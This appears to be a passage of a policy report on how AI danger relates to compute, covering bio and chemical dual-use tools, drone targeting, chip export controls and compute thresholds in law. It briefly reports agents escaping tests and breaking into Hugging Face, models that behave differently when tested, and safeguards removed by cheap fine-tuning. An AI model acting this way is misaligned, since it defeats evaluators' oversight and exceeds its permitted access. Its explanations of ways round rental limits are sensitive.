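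A red rating means that a tool has a worrying function, such as predicting which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, not that anyone has used it to make a weapon. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies report, notes that biological models still have limited ability to predict how a disease develops. Users have to decide which of a model's suggestions are plausible and then test them in a laboratory. The main barriers to using a specialised model are therefore usually scientific expertise and experimental work, since the model itself is often free to download.

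### Agents that operate the specialised tools

General models may weaken the first of those barriers. An AI agent can choose a specialised tool, run it, read the output and plan the next step, all of which used to require a trained scientist. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, examines the risks of agents using such tools. Zakaria also warns that connecting a design tool to a general model could make misuse easier, and that a tool isn't necessarily safe because it is hard to use.

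Frontier compute can matter indirectly, because a specialised tool may need only a single chip while the agent that uses it well may come from one of the largest training runs. But a scientist who can already operate the tool gains much less from the agent than a beginner does, and the beginner still has to make and test the tool's designs in a laboratory before they are of much use.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center say the danger comes from frontier models, biological data and manufacturing together. On that view, a company that screens DNA orders can still stop an attacker who has a complete design. The researchers' most immediate concern is that language models and open tools help people search papers and troubleshoot their work.

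### A chemical warning from 2022

Chemistry provided an early example of a specialised model with a dangerous second use. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers at a small company took AI software they used to find medicines and rule out toxic ones, and made it search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons.

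The work predated ChatGPT and needed nothing like a frontier model. It did not produce a weapon, since the researchers made none of the molecules, and the toxicity predictions may be wrong. States had developed chemical weapons decades before such software existed, so attackers did not necessarily need a long list of new candidates. Making a molecule requires chemical skill, suitable equipment and ingredients that governments may control. These were the main barriers in 2022, and a larger model would not have supplied the ingredients.

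### Drones that follow their own targets

Military drones are closer to the digital harms, because buyers can get the physical parts from ordinary suppliers. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which the other side tries to jam. With onboard targeting, the pilot selects a target while the link works, and software follows the target for the last part of the flight.

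Recognising a vehicle in a video takes much less computing than answering a question. A small image-recognition model needs around 10 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, it needs

(10 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 30 = 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>

operations a second. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Russian drone called the V2U. Nvidia sells such modules for robots and cameras, at prices in the hundreds of dollars, and rates them at tens of trillions of operations a second.

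Training also takes little compute. If each image takes three times as many operations in training as in use, training on 100,000 images a hundred times each takes 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. One data-centre chip doing 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish in 50 minutes. The total is about one thirty-millionth of the European Union's threshold, so no limit on large training runs could plausibly cover it.

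The military benefit may still be large. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800 at the middle of those ranges. The hit rates are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and jamming, weather and pilots' skill vary widely along the front.

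Bondar was describing partial autonomy, in which people still choose the targets. Distinguishing soldiers from civilians without human help would be much harder for software, though a careless attacker might not wait for a reliable solution. For an army, the main barriers are producing drones in quantity, collecting battlefield video for training, and testing the software against new forms of jamming. A small armed group would also need explosives, but neither it nor an army needs a frontier model.

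### Intelligence analysis and planning

Armies have more use for large models when they need to read reports, compare sources and plan operations. Suppose an intelligence service collects 10 million documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long, and reads them with a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's V3 does. That takes

2 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × 1,000 = 7.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>

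operations a day, or about 86 chips at 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. If agents process a hundred times as many tokens while comparing and checking the documents, the service needs about 8,600 chips. A drone needs one small module. Restricting a rival's supply of data-centre chips could therefore slow its intelligence work while leaving its drones unaffected.

Quality also matters more here. A planner that misses a connection in a long chain of evidence may send forces to the wrong place, and an army with a slightly better model than its enemy's may act first. But people can get some of this help without training a model or owning a large cluster. CBS News reports that, according to Anthropic, an Iran-linked user had Claude develop targeting recommendations against American naval forces. The Indian Express adds that others sought help with code for missiles, armed drones and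 other conventional weapons, with six cases tied to users in China, Russia and Yemen. They, too, used models older than the Fable and Mythos class.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how good the recommendations were. A model without recent satellite images or radio intercepts may produce a confident-sounding plan from outdated public information. Most users are probably limited mainly by their lack of access to secret data and to the forces needed to act on it. States are the most likely to have both.

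### How far the danger follows frontier compute

The claim that dangerous capability depends on frontier compute is strongest for work that would otherwise require a scarce expert. Anthropic's doubts about CB-2 grew with Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of its time, and specialised alternatives cannot plan a whole project. Large-scale intelligence analysis also needs a lot of compute, though more for running models than for training them. The claim is wrong for drone targeting and most biological design tools, because their developers need neither a frontier model nor a frontier cluster.

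Frontier developers may not control even expert advice for long. If downloadable models trail the frontier by four months, anyone could have downloaded a model that matches Mythos 5 by about October 2026. The lag may well be longer for this kind of work, as it was for long hacking tasks.

The risk a model adds also depends heavily on who uses it. A lone beginner may get excellent advice and still fail because they lack skill, materials or equipment, while a state weapons programme may have all three and lack only a specialist in one narrow field. Frontier models are therefore likely to help well-equipped programmes most, and the states that run these programmes are also the users best able to steal a model's weights or train their own model.

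## What do controls on chips and cloud computing achieve?

A state that wants to train a frontier model, or run one across its army, needs tens of thousands of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in detail for governing AI through compute, which a government could use to see who is building powerful systems, steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules.

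The 19 researchers, some of them then at OpenAI, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can copy them. They argue that compute is easier to control because regulators can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few suppliers make it. Like Barnett, they argue that regulators could not find every running copy of a model once it exists, so rules on how people use AI need support from rules on how developers make it.

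### How the four properties have held up

Frontier training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show who is using its chips, or even whether they are being used for AI. Governments may also know little about data centres on their own territory. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which suggests that the government had lacked reliable figures.

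Access to compute can be restricted because a chip's owner can disconnect other users, and two customers cannot use the same computing power at the same moment. A published algorithm has neither property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But export controls mostly determine who may own a chip, and owners rent chips out, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still pay for time on one in Malaysia.

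Officials can count chips and look up their specifications, but they have to decide which specifications matter. The 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, although the slower links made training more awkward. The 2023 rule closed this gap by relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

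The concentration of suppliers has changed least. One company still makes all the EUV machines, and another still dominates accelerators. This concentration lets a government deny access, but it also gives excluded buyers a strong reason to develop substitutes. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of their approach, along with better algorithms and small specialised models that are dangerous despite using little compute. Drone targeting and biological design tools have since shown that these small models are a serious limitation of the approach.

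### Four years of American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, has changed its approach several times.

| Date | Main change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment going to China | Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the limits |
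| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits, and licences for chips sent elsewhere for companies with headquarters in China | Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese chip designers had to find other memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences for chips and a control on some model weights | The government never enforced it |
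| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licences for H200-class chips going to China | Licences for about 879,000 chips; deliveries unknown |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from listed countries | In force since 19 November |

The first rule covered both chips and the machines for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). If it had covered only chips, China could still have bought the machines and made its own chips.

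The December 2024 rules depend on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control an item made entirely abroad if the maker used American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the new version covers foreign chipmaking machines containing any American chip, and presumes that every such machine contains one. American officials can therefore restrict equipment that never enters the United States. Their earlier controls on AI hardware focused on logic chips, although an accelerator also needs fast memory.

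The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt at such controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the rule, combined chip controls with a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

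The next major change eased restrictions on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application to sell H200-class chips there on its merits, subject to conditions. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory.

### The rule of November 2026

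Renting computing power remained the obvious way around these controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips after demand from China moved abroad, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, extends the controls to rented computing power.

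A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will give a company from a listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The listed countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Officials will decide applications case by case.

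The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also apply to chips already installed. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs permission if it later rents too much of their capacity to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule is unclear about which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

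Suppliers have to investigate the data centre's customers and keep records of what they learn. If a data centre withholds the information, officials will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An ordinary identity check may therefore not be enough, and the supplier may need to know whom the data centre's customers serve.

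The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers, but the rule's summary names only the five. Companies with American parents don't need the licence for the five countries, but monthly reports must state what arrived, how much, and who was involved.

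Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see and which the government says do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption requires a report, and the customer must use the computing only for recommendations. The same chips could train a language model overnight, so the exemption is reliable only if the data centre's operator knows what its customers run.

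The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese chip designer to have its chips made abroad through a company in a third country. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to do so. The change affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers without prior approval will face immediate disruption.

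Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. Repeal changes little in practice, since nobody had enforced these provisions. But the new controls cover chips and their use and don't replace the control on weights, even though a thief who copies a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it.

### What 12 million TPP can do

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. TPP counts in trillions, so one chip has

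1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

and the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Developers often train in 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast. If 40 percent of its rated speed goes to useful work, 758 chips perform

758 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 = 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>

operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 90 days. The table shows how long they would take to complete some training runs.

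| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about a month |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 weeks |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 months |
| The European Union's threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | nearly 13 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53 years |

Using 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8-bit arithmetic, but less efficiently than the table assumes. Its reported 2.788 million chip-hours are equivalent to running 758 chips for five months.

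The threshold therefore prevents companies from renting enough compute for a frontier training run without a licence. Completing Grok 4's run in 90 days would take more than 160,000 H100s. But a company could repeat V3's training run without renting more than the rule allows, and V3 came fairly close to the frontier in December 2024. Improving an existing model takes even less compute. At V3's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on adding reasoning to create R1 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 758 chips.

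The threshold also allows a lot of inference. Suppose ten groups of 72 chips each hold a one-terabyte model, and each agent needs 20 gigabytes for its record, as in the earlier rack example. H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold about 2,400 agents in total. H200s, with the same TPP but 141 gigabytes each, could hold nearly 4,600. Actual numbers would be lower because of speed, but the comparison shows that TPP is a better measure of a chip's value for training than for running agents.

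A company could also rent from several providers. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that operate as a single pooled resource, so splitting a cluster between two connected buildings doesn't help it stay under the threshold. But if ten unconnected data centres each rented the company 700 chips, it would have 7,000 without crossing the threshold at any site. These chips would be poorly suited to a single training run, in which chips constantly exchange results, though the company could use them for experiments.

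An older provision limits this tactic. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that chips are "for" a Chinese company, and need a licence, if that company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. In the example, each site would need at least 1,400 chips and other substantial customers. The company would have to find ten such providers whose suppliers did not object.

The controls depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it intends to do. A fraud gang in an allied country can rent as many chips as it can afford, and so can a careless laboratory whose agents might escape from a test. The controls were designed for rivalry between states and do not address most of the digital harms described in earlier sections.

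### Can the government regulate a service?

The rule may also face a legal challenge. Export law covers commodities, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority.

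The office had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but WilmerHale still described it as proposed legislation in November. A company that challenged the rule could ask why the office had sought a new law if it already had the authority.

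The government can reply that the new licence applies to the export or transfer of a chip, and that the rental only determines whether the licence is needed. That argument seems strongest for new shipments. It is weaker for a chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre for two years and has only changed customers. The government also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, and it tells companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves, although many of them had relied on the government's own published advice.

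WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. If the officials who decide on licences were reluctant to issue the rule, they may grant exceptions freely.

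### How many chips get around the controls

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access provides about a quarter of China's AI compute. Suppose the new rule ended all of it. If China's remaining compute doubled every year, it would take about five months to grow back to the previous total:

ln(1 / 0.75) / ln(2) ≈ 0.42 years

This is a noticeable but not crippling setback. It would be worse for a developer that rents nearly all its best chips abroad, and much milder if officials grant many licences.

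Estimates of smuggling are less certain. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales and the manufacturer may not know where a chip goes after the first buyer. The middle estimate is about 185 times the number of H100s the November threshold allows.

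The same company can be involved in both smuggling chips and renting them out. American authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based firm, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The suspicions about Megaspeed are unproven, but the case shows how hard it is to tell legal rental from diversion when a middleman owns the chips.

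The largest flow of chips to China may come from sales that the American government has approved. If all 879,000 licensed chips are H200s and all arrive, China will gain about half as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had. A tenth of those chips, working together at 40 percent of their rated speed, could complete Grok 4's training run in five and a half months.

Restricting the rental of 758 chips is easier to reconcile with licensing the sale of 879,000 if the government's aim is to decide which Chinese companies get chips, and on what terms, rather than to deny chips to all of them. But a licence condition is harder to enforce once the chip is in China, because American officials can't disconnect it the way an overseas data centre can disconnect a customer.

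### Checking customers

Cloud providers are well placed to notice a large training run because they bill by the chip-hour and so already know how much compute each account uses. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring providers to verify their customers' identities and report very large users to a regulator, though the researchers disagree about which of these policies would be desirable. After an accident, a provider could use the same records to shut down the system and identify who had been running it.

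President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for checks on foreign cloud customers and for reports on large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule reintroduces customer checks by making chip suppliers responsible for finding out whom overseas data centres serve.

This gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, because they need more chips. But the checks have weaknesses that more paperwork may not fix. A Chinese company can rent computing power through an intermediary whose owners are hard to trace, and each provider sees only the computing it supplies. The new rule's monthly reports cover shipments to American-owned companies in the five added countries, so officials couldn't use them to total one customer's rentals from ten providers. A regulator that received usage reports from every large provider could add them up. It would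 also hold a list of who is training what and when, which Sastry and colleagues warn would be an attractive target for spies.

Providers could learn more without reading their customers' data. Training and inference produce different network traffic, since a chatbot constantly exchanges messages with users while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that would keep a secure log of their work, which a developer could later show to an inspector. They caution that many of these techniques are at an early stage. Today a provider can probably distinguish a huge training run from a shopping site's recommender system, but it would find it much harder to tell what a particular model is learning.

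### Chips that report where they are

A government could also try to track the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which manufacturers give every AI chip an identifier and sellers report each transfer. Few factories make advanced chips, so it would be difficult to produce a large unregistered supply. But the registry would rely on sellers' reports, and a smuggler could falsely report that a chip is still in a warehouse in Johor.

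Some proposals would therefore make the chip prove its approximate location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 38 milliseconds to go there and back. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or its network may be busy.

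Location checks work only if nobody can extract a chip's key and use it to answer from another machine. The owner also has to keep the chip online, or officials have to treat a chip that stops responding as suspicious. Even accurate location checks don't prevent remote use, because a company in Shenzhen can rent a chip that really is in Malaysia. Location checks would help against smuggling, and the November rule addresses remote access, so neither can replace the other.

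The Chip Security Act, a bill in both houses of Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The American chip industry opposes it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that requiring them could damage global trust in American chips. The industry has an obvious commercial interest, but foreign customers may well hesitate to buy a chip that reports to another country's government. A trial on a limited number of chips would give Congress better evidence than either side has now.

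### What China makes for itself

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading model at the time, had about four-fifths of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. At Kessler's upper limit, Huawei's output would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, or 1 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Other analysts thought Huawei could make more, and its output has probably grown since.

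Equipment and memory both limit that growth. Chinese factories have to work without EUV machines. The American controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, and none of its three main makers is Chinese.

Huawei has shown that its chips can train large models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent of their rated speed. That is a respectable rate, though Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than other developers do. Others have found it harder to switch from Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Ascend chips, and had returned to Nvidia's for training while still using Huawei's for inference.

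The difference is plausible because inference tolerates chip faults better than training does. A fault in one of a thousand chips serving customers interrupts a few answers, whereas a fault during training can halt the whole run. Chinese chips are therefore likely to replace Nvidia's in inference first, and inference is also what a country needs to spread AI through its economy and army.

### A wider gap or faster substitution?

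The best evidence that the controls have constrained Chinese developers is the effort they made to avoid them. Some rented chips in other countries, and some bought smuggled ones. Few would have accepted the cost and legal risk if domestic chips had been just as good. DeepSeek has stayed near the frontier without overtaking it, which is consistent with such a constraint.

The effect on the quality of Chinese models seems smaller. Suppose the controls left a developer with half the compute it would otherwise have had. If methods improve sixfold a year, it would need

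ln(2) / ln(6) ≈ 0.39 years

or less than five months, to make up the loss. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months on general tests. Halving compute would therefore be enough to explain the whole lag. Had the controls cut Chinese developers' compute by three-quarters, the expected delay would be about nine months, and one would have to believe that without the controls they would now be ahead. It is more likely that the controls cost less than that, or that Chinese developers made up part of the loss through better methods and distillation.

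The lag also has other causes. Z.ai and MiniMax spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did on research compute, and they would probably have lagged even without controls. Nobody can observe what China would have achieved with unrestricted access to chips. Test scores also don't measure how many customers a developer can serve, and a shortage of chips may be limiting that number for Chinese companies more than it limits the quality of their best models.

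Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Chinese developers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and their purchases pay for Huawei's next design. China has also retaliated with its own controls, such as those on gallium. This criticism has some force, but China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls did not start that effort, though they may have accelerated it. China's progress has also been uneven, and slowest in lithography.

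The January 2026 policy of licensing H200s is partly a response to this criticism. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to stop using its software, and Huawei loses customers. However, at the rate Kessler gave for 2025, Huawei would need more than five years to match the computing power of 879,000 H200s. He expected most or all of Huawei's chips to go to buyers in China. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales will take little business from it. The licences would then add a great deal to China's computing power now, but might delay its chip industry only modestly.

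## What can rules on model developers catch?

OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may well be the first to train a dangerous model, but American export controls do not limit how many chips these companies can buy. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have therefore written rules for model developers. These rules have to single out a few developers from many thousands, and they mostly do so by training compute, revenue or both.

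### Whom the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That threshold still applied in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $390 million, based on its 2025 revenue. According to CADE's *European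 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers only where talks fall short.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

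New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses a revenue test and, unlike California's law, requires outside audits.

A revenue test exempts small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. Epoch AI's figures imply that MiniMax earned about $50 million in the first nine months of 2025, yet anyone can download its open-weight models. A company that gives its weights away may stay under the $500 million revenue threshold while its models spread further than those of a company that sells access.

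### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend compute as an initial filter. They argue that a threshold should identify which models need closer scrutiny, and that this scrutiny should determine what the developer has to do. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers plan their compute in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists and can check the compute figure against a cloud provider's records. Few developers would cross the threshold by accident. At DeepSeek's rental price, and with H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million and 10<sup>26</sup> about $140 million.

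The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and lets a developer argue that a model above the compute threshold is not among the most advanced. Pointing to the model's safeguards is not enough. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, but work on such designations has barely begun. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models.

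Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Better data, post-training and longer reasoning at inference can all make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the two models were closer in training compute than in size. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula 6 × N × D, Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

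Hooker's point about change is stronger. If better methods cut the compute a model needs threefold each year, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023, when the threshold was negotiated, would need about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later, or 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> if the cut were sixfold. More models are also crossing the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably do so within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to a change. Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves with the latest models, combined with other measures of risk.

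Whether the threshold should rise over time depends on the kind of danger. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A rising threshold suits dangers that come from a model being ahead of everyone else's defences. But a model that can take over a weakly defended network can still do so after better models appear, and a rising threshold could exempt later models with the same ability from the extra duties.

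### Four models and what the thresholds miss

| Model | Compute that counts | Above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above California's 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, a frontier model | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Yes, 50 times | Yes, 5 times |
| A small model distilled from a frontier model | about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3, modified by an outsider to reason | about 5% on top of V3's 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No | No |
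| Evo 2, a biology model | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | No | No |

Suppose the distilled model has 8 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens written by a larger model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. Training the small model and generating its data take

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup>

2 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>12</sup> = 7.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>

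operations, or 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in total. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. Even if the developer discarded nine answers out of ten, the total would be less than a twelfth of the threshold. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, however large that was. If it did, the rule would cover every distilled model, including one that does nothing more dangerous than summarise emails.

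The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its new provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's own upgrade of V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as training V3. An outsider who had done the same work would have fallen far below that threshold, even though the work changed what the model could do.

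A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model that the law treats as posing systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its test today. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. He cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes.

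Evo 2 falls outside the rules for a different reason. Under the Commission's guide, a general-purpose model must be trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold but generates DNA sequences. The Commission's examples exclude models that only play chess or forecast the weather, and the same reasoning would exclude a biology model even if it were trained with a hundred times the compute. President Biden's 2023 order had a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2, but the order is no longer in force.

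Compute thresholds therefore work well for the model most likely to reach a new danger first, but badly for the models that follow it. Thresholds low enough to cover the other three would also cover much harmless work. Puri found the same overlap when he considered limits on running models.

### Testing what a model can do

A law could select models by what they can do. Testing might catch a dangerous distilled or modified model whatever its training cost, but someone would first have to choose which models to test. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. Running each one once through AISI's simulated attack on a company network would cost more than $90 million, based on the $46 cost of an attempt with GLM-5.2, and would cover only one danger. This is a good reason to keep a filter, though it could include downloads or a model's family as well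 as compute.

Tests also come late, because a developer can only test a model that already exists. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers spent too little. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the Erdős problems once Epoch AI paid for more attempts. Developers have also found models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

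Even a reliable test score needs interpretation. Anthropic's specialists disagreed about how much its models helped them, and the company has reworded the threshold it judges the models against. The European Commission accepts that there are still few outside evaluators and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. A regulator could reasonably use compute to decide which developers have to test their models before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards the models need. For smaller models, it would have to rely on spot checks and evidence of misuse.

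### Different access for different users

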